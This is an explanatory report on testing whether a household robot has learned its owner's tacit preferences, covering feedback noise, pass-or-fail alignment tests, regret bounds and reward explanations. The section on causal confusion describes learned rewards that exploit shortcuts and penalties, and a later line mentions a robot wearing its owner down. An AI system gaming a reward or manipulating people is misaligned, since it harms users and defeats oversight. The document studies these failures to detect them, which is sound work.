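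Even a perfect model of the owner's preference will miss some choices, because the owner doesn't always choose the same way. The technician can estimate how often by repeating some pairs without saying so. If each answer is wrong with probability e, and errors are independent, two answers to the same question agree when both are right or both are wrong:

self-consistency = (1 − e)² + e²

If the owner repeats their answer 82% of the time, their error rate e is 0.1, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A robot that knew the owner's preference perfectly would then score about 90%, and a technician who required 95% would reject it. The same assumption lets the technician correct the robot's score. A robot that scores 80% against answers that are wrong 10% of the time agrees with the underlying preference on (0.8 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 87.5% of pairs.

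In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently people judged the same pairs of videos, which showed a robot arm moving cans into bins. Each of the 42 participants compared 105 pairs, plus ten unannounced repeats. Half used a plain screen with two videos side by side. The other half used a system that highlighted unusual features of each movement, marked key moments in the video and suggested a break when answers became inconsistent.

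| Display | Same answer on repeats | Best score a perfect model could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Two videos | 79% | 88% |
| Videos with aids | 89% | 94% |

The last column applies the formula above and is not a result from the study. People with the aids were significantly more consistent but not significantly more confident, so an owner's confidence is a poor substitute for repeating questions. The aids may also have changed what people cared about. Someone who sees the arm's speed highlighted in every pair can become very consistent by judging speed alone. A technician who uses such aids in the test should check that the owner makes the same choices without them.

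Ten repeats are enough to estimate average consistency across 21 people, but not the consistency of one owner. If an owner gives the same answer on eight of ten repeats, the 95% interval for their consistency runs from 49% to 94%. If the repeats come too soon, the owner may also remember their first answers and look more consistent than they are.

The formula also tends to overestimate the highest score a model can achieve, because errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose half the pairs are toss-ups and the owner is certain about the rest. The owner repeats 75% of their answers, and a perfect model would also score 75%, but the formula gives 85%. The technician can reduce this problem by sorting the repeats into close and easy pairs and estimating the limit for each group separately. Systematic mistakes have the opposite effect, making the robot look better than it is. An owner who never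 looks at the laptop will repeat the same choices every time, and a robot that learns to ignore the laptop could score 100%.

Researchers also measure consistency in different ways, so a verifier should check the formula before comparing percentages. Zhang and colleagues repeated 20 scenes and counted how many of the yes-or-no decisions about individual actions stayed the same. Someone who picks one of five actions the first time and a different one the second time has changed their mind completely, but their consistency is still 60% because they left the other three actions unpicked both times.

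### How a high score can come with bad behaviour

A robot can pass the held-out test and still behave badly, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained neural networks to score simulated robot behaviour, using 52,326 computer-generated comparisons for each of three tasks. The comparisons came from a known true reward function, so the researchers could check the results against it. They tested each network on new comparisons, then trained the robot to maximise the network's score.

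| Task | New comparisons predicted | Success using the learned reward | Success using the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function scored the bad behaviour higher than the behaviour that worked, so the robots were not simply failing to learn it.

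The feeding task shows how this happens. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front. The network learned to reduce the difference in position between the spoon and the mouth along one direction, when it should have learned to reduce the distance between them. The two are the same in front of the face, but past the mouth the difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the robot tried to take the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to go with slightly better scores in the training data, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

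Suppose the laptop always stood on the left of the table while the mug robot was learning. The rules "move right" and "stay away from the laptop" then explain the owner's choices equally well, and both predict every new choice as long as the laptop stays there. If the owner moves the laptop to the right, a robot that learned "move right" carries the coffee over it.

A held-out test easily misses such errors because it samples ordinary trips, while the robot looks for the trip with the highest score. Imagine 1,000 possible trips, ten of which are terrible but get higher scores from the robot than all the others. Only about 2% of random pairs include one of the ten, so the robot could predict about 98% of the owner's choices between pairs and still pick a terrible trip every time it chooses from all 1,000.

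Tien and colleagues found that some reward functions with over 99% accuracy still led to poor behaviour, and that accuracy was a poor predictor of which ones would work. Random errors in the training answers could make the robot's behaviour much worse without lowering accuracy. Hiding a relevant feature also hurt performance. When the network couldn't observe the food, feeding success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

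A reward function with three well-chosen features is less prone to this kind of error than a neural network with dozens of inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs helped in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the network needed the misleading input. A short list of features therefore reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and robots that work directly from camera images don't have such a list.

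### Attempts to fix the problem

Tien and colleagues tried to remedy this with one kind of penalty for behaviour unlike anything in the robot's training data. Performance got worse because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty as well. Later work has tried to improve the data the robot learns from.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) added a reason to each comparison. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. The usual method correctly predicted 98% of choices between familiar scenes but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. Training on a second task in which the larger cube was blue raised this to 60%, and also adding the reason "the cube is larger" raised it to 82%. Giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons was enough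 to reach 78%. The new method separates the part of the robot's internal description of a movement that matches the reason from the rest, then trains the robot to explain the choice using the matching part.

When the robot worked from images, the usual method got only 17% right after the swap, far worse than guessing, because it followed the colour almost every time. An owner who saw that robot only in its training scenes would have seen little sign of the problem.

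A program wrote all the reasons in this study, and all of them were correct. An owner can't supply such reasons for a tacit preference. A wrong reason could hide the real preference, as misleading speech can when a robot learns from pushes.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a method that places each new trip in a ranked list by comparing it with trips already there. The comparisons don't require reasons. Finding a trip's place among 15 others takes about four comparisons, and its position then implies how it compares with all 15. The method selects the trips whose rank would give the most information about the reward function.

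The researchers tested the new method in simple grid worlds with built-in false clues. In one, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. A learner can wrongly conclude that the aim is to keep the water still, and so stop anywhere. The new method earned a higher average reward than standard training in all six tasks, but the researchers ran each only five times and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The method is sensitive to wrong answers. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all four comparisons are right only 66% of the time, and a single mistake puts the trip in the wrong place and produces several false comparisons.

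None of these methods makes it safe to skip testing the robot's behaviour, and none has yet been shown to work on tacit preferences in a real home.

### Testing the behaviour the robot would choose

The technician should include in the test the trip that the robot scores highest. The owner compares it with good alternatives, such as a trip they demonstrated or the one the average owner's weights would produce. If the owner repeatedly prefers the alternative, the robot has failed the test, even if it predicted other choices well. The technician should watch the robot's chosen trip in simulation first, then with an empty mug.

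Next, the technician rearranges the objects in the room to separate the owner's concern from whatever usually goes with it, then lets the robot plan again. In the method that Ngui and colleagues proposed, the person giving feedback also rearranges the objects, but the robot's movement stays the same.

| Change | What the robot may have learned instead |
|---|---|
| Move the laptop to the other side of the table | Keep to the right |
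| Take away the apple that always stood beside the laptop | Avoid the apple |
| Replace the laptop with a closed book of the same size | Avoid anything flat and dark |
| Put a tablet on the table | Avoid only this particular laptop |
| Start the mug from a different shelf | Repeat one memorised path |

The technician needs the owner's opinion for the last two rows, because nobody knows beforehand whether the owner's concern extends to tablets or how they would route the mug from the other shelf. The technician should ask what the owner would choose before the robot carries out its own choice.

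Scores for different layouts should stay separate. If the robot predicts all five choices correctly in each of three layouts and gets all five wrong in a fourth, its combined score of 15 out of 20 hides the fact that it fails every time the laptop is on the right. Testing more choices in the three familiar layouts would raise the combined score without correcting the fault.

### Completing the task and satisfying the preference

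Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements. Developers usually judge these models by whether the robot completes the task, so a robot that delivers the mug to the right place gets a perfect score even if the owner hates the route it took.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 312 simulated tasks for *LIBERO-PeRM*, which scores task completion and preference satisfaction separately. The preferences include moving higher, keeping away from the stove, picking up a mug by its handle and choosing dairy products. Each run gets a preference score of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and the score is 0 if the robot fails the task.

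The researchers first tested six existing models that had not been trained on preferences, giving them the task and the preference in writing. The best, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the tasks that came with a preference about movement, but its satisfaction score was only 24.4%. For preferences about how to handle an object, it completed every task and scored 25.0% for satisfaction. It completed only 19.1% of tasks when the preference affected which object to choose. The written preference seems to have had little effect on what the robot did. The test did not include newer models such as π0.7, which may do better.

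Training on demonstrations helped a great deal, as long as the layout stayed the same:

| π0.5 after training on preferences | Tasks completed | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar layouts | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| New layouts, same tasks and preferences | 37.5% | 28.4% |

Failed tasks score zero, so the lower satisfaction score partly reflects tasks the robot couldn't do. Dividing the second column by the first gives the average satisfaction among completed tasks, which is about 97% in familiar layouts and 76% in new ones. So when the room changed, the robot satisfied the preference less well in the tasks it completed, but its ability to complete tasks fell much more. A verifier who saw only the combined score could mistake an inability to do the task for a misunderstood preference, which needs a different repair.

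Li and colleagues also found that a robot can satisfy two preferences together without having learned each one. They trained the model on one preference alone and combined with a second, then asked for the second alone. The model completed 37.5% of those tasks but never satisfied the second preference. The technician should therefore test the mug robot's distance from the laptop and height above the table separately as well as together. For the same total number of demonstrations, using more layouts worked better than recording more demonstrations in each of fewer layouts, which is a reason to rearrange the table during teaching too.

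The benchmark can't show whether a model has learned a tacit preference, because it covers only preferences that someone can write down and a program can score. It also has no real robots or long-term users. Its practice of scoring separately is still easy to use at home. For each trip, the technician can record whether the mug arrived unspilled and, separately, whether the owner would have chosen that route over the alternative.

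### Telling drift from noise

A robot that passes the test in its first week can make wrong predictions by its tenth. The owner's preference may have changed, the household may have bought a bigger laptop, or a software update may have altered how the arm moves. The technician can keep about 20 of the original pairs and repeat them after a month and after every update.

Some answers will change by chance. If the owner repeated 82% of their answers in the first week, they should repeat about 16 of the 20 a month later. Chance alone would leave 14 or fewer unchanged about 14% of the time, so that result is a reason to ask more questions but not to retrain the robot. Chance would leave 11 or fewer unchanged only about 0.5% of the time, so in that case something has probably changed. Both probabilities assume that the 82% is accurate, and a few repeated questions aren't enough to establish that.

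The direction of the changes also helps distinguish a real shift in preference from noise, because a real shift tends to move answers the same way. If nine answers changed and eight of them moved towards the trip nearer the laptop, the owner has probably become less worried about the laptop, since chance would move eight or more of the nine in that direction only about 2% of the time. This reasoning works only if the owner's first answers were evenly balanced, because someone who originally picked the farther trip in every pair can change only towards the nearer one.

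The technician should also keep a copy of the weights that passed the first test, and use both the old and the current weights to predict a new set of choices.

| Old weights | Current weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict well | Predict well | Nothing important has changed |
| Predict badly | Predict well | The owner or household changed, and the robot followed |
| Predict well | Predict badly | The robot learned something wrong after the test |
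| Predict badly | Predict badly | The owner has a new concern, or has become less consistent |

The second row is good news only if the robot didn't cause the change itself, for example by wearing the owner down. So the new choices should let the owner have either trip without effort or delay.

### When the corrections stop

A falling number of corrections does not prove that the robot has learned. The owner may be correcting it less often because they approve of its behaviour, because they have given up, or because they were in another room.

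Of the reasons corrections might fall, the owner's absence is the easiest to check. Suppose the owner corrects 12 of 60 trips in the first week and 3 of 60 in the fourth, which looks like a fall from 20% to 5%. If the owner watched every trip in the first week but only 15 in the fourth, the rate among watched trips is still 20%. The robot should count only the trips that somebody could have corrected.

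Checking for resignation requires a more active test. The technician can ask the owner's permission to include a few trips of a kind the owner rejected in the first week, at unannounced times and with an empty mug. An owner who corrects nearly all of them is still paying attention and willing to object, so their silence about the other trips is some evidence that they accept them. If they correct only half, the true rate of objectionable trips may be about twice the rate of corrections. If they correct none, the technician should offer the original choice again to find out whether they have changed their mind or stopped bothering. The forecasting models described earlier can't distinguish these two explanations because they don't predict whether the owner will step in.

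Complete silence from the owner is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the owner would object to a share p of trips, the chance of no objections in 20 trips is (1 − p)²⁰. When p is 14%, that chance is still about 5%, so 20 trips without a complaint can't rule out a robot that gets one trip in seven wrong. If the owner mentions only half of what bothers them, the error rate that can't be ruled out rises to about 28%. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more by the same standard would take 299 trips without a complaint, all watched by an owner who always speaks up.

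## Condensing a user's choices into a short pass-or-fail test

Testing a robot on new choices takes a lot of the owner's time, much of it spent on questions that almost any robot would get right. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest set of questions that separates robots that share a person's preference from robots that don't. They compare this set to a driver's test that a person could give to any robot.

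The owner chooses between pairs of trips, and these choices serve as the answer key for testing the robot. They should be held-out choices, which the robot hasn't learned from. The technician then checks whether the robot scores the owner's chosen trip higher in each pair. The technician can reuse the key after a software update, or to test a replacement robot, without asking the owner to choose again.

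### What a pass should mean

Brown and colleagues define approximate alignment in terms of regret. A robot is aligned to within ε if, from every starting situation:

best achievable score − score of the robot's behaviour ≤ ε

A good average is not enough, because a single situation with a regret above ε disqualifies the robot. The ideal test is then the shortest list of questions that keeps two error rates within chosen limits:

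- the chance that a robot with too much regret passes (a false pass)
- the chance that an aligned robot fails (a false failure)

The limits on false failures and false passes can differ. A household might tolerate false failures 10% of the time, since they only lead to more teaching, but false passes just 1% of the time.

The test has to accept a whole region of weights, because quite different weights can lead the robot to choose the same trip on every table it will ever encounter. Comparing the robot's weights with the owner's would therefore not work, even if somebody knew both.

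### How each choice cuts the possibilities in half

Suppose the mug stays equally level on every trip, so only closeness to the table (weight w1) and distance from the laptop (weight w2) matter. For each pair, the technician subtracts the features of the trip the owner rejected from those of the trip they chose. If the choice reflects the owner's preference, then:

w1 × (difference in F1) + w2 × (difference in F2) > 0

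On a graph of w1 against w2, the weights that satisfy this lie on one side of a straight line through the origin, so each choice rules out half of the graph.

| Choice | Difference in F1, closeness to table | Difference in F2, distance from laptop | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.2 | w2/w1 is below 3 |
| B | −0.3 | 0.5 | w2/w1 is above 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | w2/w1 is below 5 |

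Choices A and B together force w1 to be positive and leave only ratios between 0.6 and 3. The technician can drop choice C, because any ratio below 3 is also below 5. With more features, redundant choices are hard to spot by eye, so a computer removes one choice at a time and searches for weights that satisfy all the others but violate that one. If no such weights exist, the choice is redundant.

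A robot with weights of 1 and 1 scores the owner's chosen trip higher by 0.4 on A and by 0.2 on B, so it passes. A robot with weights of 1 and 4 gets 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on A, so it picks the wrong trip and fails. This robot would have passed a test made only of choice C, where it gets 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The owner's true weights of 1 and 2 from the earlier example pass, and the robot that had learned a laptop weight of 5 fails.

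A robot can pass with weights that are within the accepted range but still wrong. For example, a robot with weights of 1 and 0.7 passes. It would choose a trip that is 0.5 closer to the table but 0.4 nearer the laptop than the alternative, because 0.5 − (0.7 × 0.4) is positive, but the owner would score that trip 0.3 lower. The test needs another question to catch this robot.

### Which guarantees survive a tacit preference

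Brown and colleagues proved that a complete test is possible for someone who can write down their reward function. In each situation, the examiner works out the best actions and compares them with all the worse ones. Each comparison makes a cut through the space of possible weights, and any robot whose weights lie strictly inside all the cuts behaves perfectly by that person's standard. This excludes a robot whose weights are all zero, because it lies on the cuts rather than inside them. Such a robot is indifferent between all trips and might do anything.

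The theorem assumes that the robot uses the same features as the person and always chooses the behaviour it scores highest. The examiner can then read the robot's weights, query its scores for individual situations or for future behaviour, or have it compare trips. In a simulated island world, two comparisons were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering on land, and the other that it preferred crossing land to crossing water.

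An owner with a tacit preference can't write down a reward function, so the examiner can't work out which comparisons the test needs. Brown and colleagues build an approximate test from the choices the person has made. This test can't guarantee against false passes, because the person may never have been asked the question that would expose a bad robot. In the feeding task described earlier, for example, comparisons of ordinary movements would not catch a robot that would take the spoon behind the person's head.

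Good robots can also fail the test. If the owner chose between two poor trips, a robot that ranks them the other way round fails, even though it would never take either. Dropping redundant questions still changes no robot's result, and the same test works for any robot that scores trips with the same features.

Robots that turn camera images directly into movement are harder to test, because they may have no scores to compare. Brown and colleagues proved that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment for such a robot without further assumptions. For example, a robot with a 90% chance of picking the right route each time has a 35% chance of picking it ten times in a row.

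### From 100 choices to six

To build a test from a person's choices, Brown and colleagues follow four steps:

1. Ask comparison questions chosen by information gain, and keep the answers along with a sample of weights that fit them.
2. Remove duplicate questions.
3. Average the sampled weights, and remove any question on which the chosen trip doesn't beat the other by at least ε under that average.
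4. Remove redundant questions.

The experiments used a driving simulator and simulated people whose true preference weights were known. The best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one of these needed only six of the 100 choices it started from. Collecting more than 50 choices improved accuracy very little.

The 100% means that the six questions produced the same verdicts as a much longer questionnaire. The researchers counted a robot as truly aligned if its weights agreed with the true weights on every question that passed the ε filter, from a pool of more than 1,000. They did not check whether the robots that passed would also drive well.

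In a pilot with real human choices, the test's accuracy peaked at 72%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because the researchers had aimed for a roughly even mix of aligned and misaligned robots. They supplied the choices themselves. To label a robot as aligned, they looked at a single trajectory that was optimal under its weights and judged whether it seemed reasonable, a procedure they call "unjustified". The 72% is the best result across many values of ε, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy. As ε rose, the test at first failed fewer aligned robots, because it dropped questions with unreliable answers. Beyond an ε of about 1, it passed more misaligned robots than it saved aligned ones from failing.

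This was a small first attempt, and Brown and colleagues say a full user study is still needed. It doesn't show that a six-question test is enough to approve a household robot.

### Features and behaviour the test takes for granted

If the owner rejected a trip because the arm's motor whined, and the robot has no feature for noise, the test turns that choice into a false limit on the other weights. Brown and colleagues reply that robots can now detect some missing features and ask about them, and that a test built on imperfect features may still be useful. Their pilot gives this some support, because people judged what they saw on a screen and not only the robot's features, but 72% is not strong evidence.

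The test also works only if the robot acts on the preferences it reports. Suppose the robot scores the detour higher in every comparison, but its planning software searches only paths close to the direct route. It will pass the test but still carry the coffee over the laptop. The technician can check for this by having the arm plan and perform a trip in each test scene, then comparing that trip with the one the robot scored higher. If the robot scores the detour higher but never takes it, the fault is in its planning, and asking more questions about preferences won't fix it.

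### When the answer key is wrong

Reference answers come from people, who make mistakes. If each of six answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all six are right only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A robot with exactly the owner's weights would therefore fail almost half of such tests.

A single mistake can reverse the verdicts. If the owner picks the wrong trip on choice A, the key requires a ratio above 3, so the robot with weights of 1 and 4 passes and the robot with the owner's weights fails.

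Condensing a long list of answers makes the problem worse. The owner's true weights satisfy every correct answer but violate any wrong one, so correct answers can never make a wrong one redundant. If only one of 100 answers is wrong, its question will always remain after the redundant ones are removed. At an error rate of 10%, the chance that all 100 answers are right is about 1 in 38,000, so the 53% figure is optimistic for six questions condensed from 100 unchecked answers.

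The ε filter helps by removing any answer that contradicts the average weights. But an answer can also contradict them because the owner cares about something the robot has no feature for, so the technician should check the answers the filter removed.

Asking questions more efficiently doesn't help either. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method that aims each question at the middle of the remaining region of weights. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of weights and κ rises with the precision required. In the two-feature example, where the ratio starts between 0.6 and 3, three answers that each halve the range would narrow it to a width of 0.3. The method never asks the same question twice, which saves time if the answers are consistent. But if one is wrong, the method discards the part of the region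 that contains the true weights and keeps searching the rest. Shi and Knox report no user study.

There are three simple remedies. The table shows how often a robot with exactly the owner's preference would pass a six-question test if errors are independent and each single answer is wrong 10% of the time.

| Remedy | Answers needed | Good robot passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 53% | |
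| Ask each question three times and take the majority | Up to 18 | 84% | More of the owner's time |
| Use wide-margin questions that the owner gets wrong only 5% of the time | 6 | 74% | Robots that are slightly wrong can pass |
| Allow one miss | 6 | 89% | A robot that is wrong about one thing can pass |

**Repeated questions.** The technician can save time by asking a question a third time only when the first two answers differ, which takes about 13 answers on average. Repetition won't correct mistakes that the owner makes every time. Repeating questions is most practical after condensing, when the owner has to confirm six answers instead of 100.

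**Wide-margin questions.** By the owner's true weights of 1 and 2, the chosen trip wins by 0.2 on A, 0.7 on B and 0.3 on C. At a β of 1, the owner would answer A correctly only 55% of the time. If the technician requires a margin of 0.25, the test loses A but keeps C, so it accepts ratios up to 5 and passes the robot with weights of 1 and 4. That robot's regret can exceed 0.25. For example, if one trip is 1 closer to the table and 0.3 nearer the laptop than another, the owner prefers it by 0.4, but the robot rejects it. If the technician had removed redundant questions before applying the margin, C would have been removed as redundant and then A for its small margin, leaving the ratio with no upper limit.

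If a fully condensed test allows one miss, some wrong robots will pass, because each remaining question is the only one that catches some of them. With only A and B in the test, the robot with weights of 1 and 4 would then pass. To allow a miss safely, the technician needs at least two questions for each limit, which makes the test longer again.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, build a similar allowance for mistaken answers into learning. They proved that if each answer eliminates every reward function that disagrees with it, one false answer permanently eliminates the true one. Their method collects answers in batches and keeps any reward function that agrees with at least a set share of each batch. The true reward function then survives as long as no batch contains more mistakes than the allowance.

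When a simulated person answered falsely 30% of the time, the researchers' robot scored 417 on a walking task, and one trained by a standard method scored 277. A robot using the true reward scored 473. The researchers expect a larger allowance for wrong answers to require more questions, because each batch rules out less. The guarantee also depends on the allowance being large enough. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the method allows two mistakes in each batch of ten, one batch has a 93% chance of staying within the allowance, but the chance that five in a row all do is only 69%.

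The technician can also report a score alongside the verdict. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 for complete disagreement with a person's comparisons to 1 for complete agreement. When there are no ties:

score = (matches − mismatches) / number of comparisons

A robot that matches five of six answers scores 0.67. If 10% of the answers are wrong, even a perfect robot will average only 0.8, so the technician shouldn't insist on a score of 1.

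*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the score helps people who set weights by hand. Eleven specialists adjusted eight weights for a simulated moon lander to match one expert's choices. Landers trained with the resulting weights touched down on the pad 63% of the time when the specialists had seen the score and 20% when they hadn't. However, the score treats all mismatches alike, so a robot that misjudges a near tie can get the same score as one that soaks the laptop.

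### Putting a limit on regret

A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how bad the robot's behaviour could be, but a separate line of research tries to. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how to calculate a limit on regret when nobody knows the true reward function. The robot draws many sets of weights from its belief about what the person wants and calculates the regret of its behaviour under each.

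Suppose the mug robot plans to take the direct route on the cluttered table, and the other two weights are 1 and 3. If the laptop weight is w, the detour beats the direct route by 0.5w − 1.7, so the direct route has no regret until w passes 3.4. The robot draws 100 laptop weights from its belief:

| Laptop weight | Number of draws | Regret of the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 or less | 90 | 0 |
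| 4 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.8 |

With the regrets sorted from smallest to largest, the 95th is 0.3, which statisticians call the value at risk. The robot can therefore report that it is about 95% confident that its regret is at most 0.3, within the limit of 0.5 in the verifier's written record. Planning for the worst case, as Lazzati and Metelli recommend, would give a regret of 0.8 and rule out the direct route.

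But 100 draws are a small sample, so the 95th value may be too low by chance. A standard correction uses roughly the 99th value instead, which raises the limit to 0.8, and the robot no longer qualifies. With 10,000 draws in the same proportions, the corrected limit falls back to 0.3. The extra draws take computing time but don't take any of the owner's time.

The 2017 method learned from demonstrations. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) extended this kind of calculation to preferences between demonstrations and used it to rank ways of playing Atari games by risk. Learning from preferences suits an owner who can pick the better of two trips but can't steer the arm well.

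Such a limit is only as reliable as the belief it is computed from. If the owner neglected the laptop while demonstrating and the robot mistook that for indifference, nearly all the draws will have a low laptop weight and the limit will be misleadingly small. Before relying on the 95%, a verifier should therefore check how often the owner's held-out choices contradict the belief.

### When the robot has seen enough

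A limit on regret can also tell the robot when to stop asking for demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that a robot has enough when:

P(regret ≤ ε, given the demonstrations) ≥ α

Regret is measured as a share of the gap between the best possible and random behaviour, so a regret limit ε of 0.3 allows the robot to fall 30% of the way from the best behaviour towards acting at random. A person can set this limit without knowing the scale of the reward function.

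They compared this rule with two simpler ones. One stopped when the robot's behaviour had not changed over several demonstrations, and the other when the robot matched every demonstration in a held-out set. In simulation, waiting for the behaviour to settle led to many more wrong decisions about when to stop. If an owner demonstrates only on the clear table, for example, the mug robot's behaviour will soon settle even though the robot hasn't learned what to do on the cluttered one. The held-out rule was about as accurate as the regret rule but needed more demonstrations. Older mathematical guarantees would have required between about 65,000 and 3.7 million demonstrations in a simple grid world.

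Eleven people then taught simulated robots in a grid world and on a road. With the regret rule, they had to demonstrate what to do in 22% of the possible situations in the grid world and 25% on the road, compared with 45% to 69% under the other rules. They also rated the resulting behaviour slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. 14% of their demonstrations in the grid world and 8% on the road were mistakes. In separate simulations, the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough less than 5% of the time, as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were poor.

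These participants either received a reward function or designed one themselves, so they were teaching a preference they could state. Trinh and colleagues also assume that the person and the robot share the same features. The study shows that a robot can judge when it has learned an explicit goal, but not that it can do so for a tacit preference.

The robot can reach the limit sooner by choosing which demonstrations to request. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) have the robot ask for the demonstrations that reveal most about whether its regret is acceptable. Once it knows that the owner prefers the detour on a certain table, it doesn't need to find out by how much. An earlier method asked for demonstrations where the person's next action was hardest to predict, so it could keep asking forever about a place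 where every action was equally good. Bajgar and colleagues proved an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations their method needs, even when the person makes mistakes. The proof assumes that the robot knows how often the person errs, and it covers only worlds with a finite number of situations. They tested the method in grid worlds, not on a robot arm.

Comparison questions can have a similar stopping rule. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) studied software that helps people choose the best of several options. When two options are almost tied, finding the better one can take many questions, although either would do. The paper's rule ends the questions once there is at most a 10% chance of losing more than 5% of the best option's value.

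In simulations, this saved 11% to 36% of the additional questions, and the loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of the runs that the rule stopped. But the 10% limit is guaranteed only if people's errors follow the model's assumptions. For the mug robot, the technician could estimate the owner's error rate by repeating some questions before choosing when to stop.

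## Showing users what the robot has learned

A short test lets the technician judge whether the robot has learned the owner's preferences, but it doesn't show the owner what the robot has learned. Showing the owner might reveal a problem that the test missed. There are four main ways to do this.

| Method | What the owner gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | The robot performs the trip it scores highest | The same trip can result from very different weights |
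| Description | The weights, in words or numbers | The owner has to imagine the movement |
| Contrasting cases | Trips from situations in which the robot behaves differently | Someone has to pick the right situations |
| Revealing questions | Comparison questions that also show what the robot is sure of | A robot that is confidently wrong looks as if it has finished learning |

All four also depend on the owner noticing a mistake, but an owner who can't state a preference may approve any preference the technician attributes to them.

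### Playing back the behaviour

Playback is the easiest of the four to offer. In their study of handovers and gestures, Dennler and colleagues gave participants a button that showed the behaviour the robot currently predicted they would like best. Participants could also save one behaviour as a favourite, because people in a pilot had needed to refer back to what they had seen. A technician can ask the owner to compare the two, and if the owner prefers the saved favourite, the robot has missed part of what they like.

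Research on whether playback helps people teach has given mixed results. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, had 26 people teach a robot a navigation task. Their system played back a representative sample of what the robot had learned, including successful and unsuccessful attempts. They found that this feedback can improve the robot's performance, teaching efficiency and people's understanding of the robot. But in the mug study described earlier, Merker and colleagues found that playback helped no more than giving no guidance.

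The difference may come from what people saw. Merker and colleagues showed people one trip and left them to work out what was wrong with it. A mixture of good and bad attempts gives them more information. But while it is usually easy to tell whether a robot has failed at navigation, sorting mug trips into successes and failures requires already knowing what the owner likes.

### Describing the weights

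A robot could tell its owner, "I keep the mug level and away from your laptop." That statement is true whether the laptop weight is 2 or 5, so it can't help the owner catch the error that spilled the coffee on the cluttered table. Adding the number doesn't help much, because few owners know which number matches their preference. A trade-off is easier to judge. If the uprightness weight is 3, a robot with a laptop weight of 2 will give up 0.1 of uprightness to gain 0.15 of distance from the laptop. With a laptop weight of 5, it will do so to gain only 0.06. The technician can convert these figures into degrees and centimetres, or have the arm demonstrate them.

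In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah planned an experiment to compare ways of describing a reward function, but reported no results. They argued that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they can see where its understanding has gaps. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared a broad range of explanation techniques in scenarios of varying complexity. Such a comparison can show which technique helps people understand a reward function, but an owner can understand the robot's weights perfectly and still not know whether those weights match their own preference.

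Numerical rewards may work best in simple cases and when shown with examples. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites evidence that people understand a robot better when they see demonstrations together with its numerical reward function. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) cites a finding that numerical rewards overwhelm people when the behaviour is complex, and uses demonstrations instead.

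Descriptions can also change the owner's later demonstrations. When the robot in Merker and colleagues' study named the feature it was unsure about, people's demonstrations varied more on the features it hadn't named, apparently because people were less careful about those. A technician who tells the owner about the laptop weight should therefore not infer much from how level the owner holds the mug afterwards.

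### Auditing a reward function with saliency maps

Some robots score behaviour with a neural network, which has no short list of weights to describe. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried to audit such networks with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make a map is to calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the score. Another is to blur one region at a time and record how much the score changes.

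The researchers first tested a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The network received a picture from before each move and one from after it. It should have used the first picture to find the goal and the second to check whether the agent was covering it, but the saliency map showed that it relied almost entirely on the second. The researchers guessed that it had learned the shortcut of giving a reward whenever no goal was visible, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it. When they tested this with handmade pictures and removed the goal, the network gave almost the full reward although the agent had reached nothing.

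The map had revealed a real flaw, but it was much less useful for predicting what an agent would do. In a new world with a goal in both corners, one goal always remained visible, and the network's scores were badly wrong. Yet agents trained on those scores did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored slightly higher than not reaching one.

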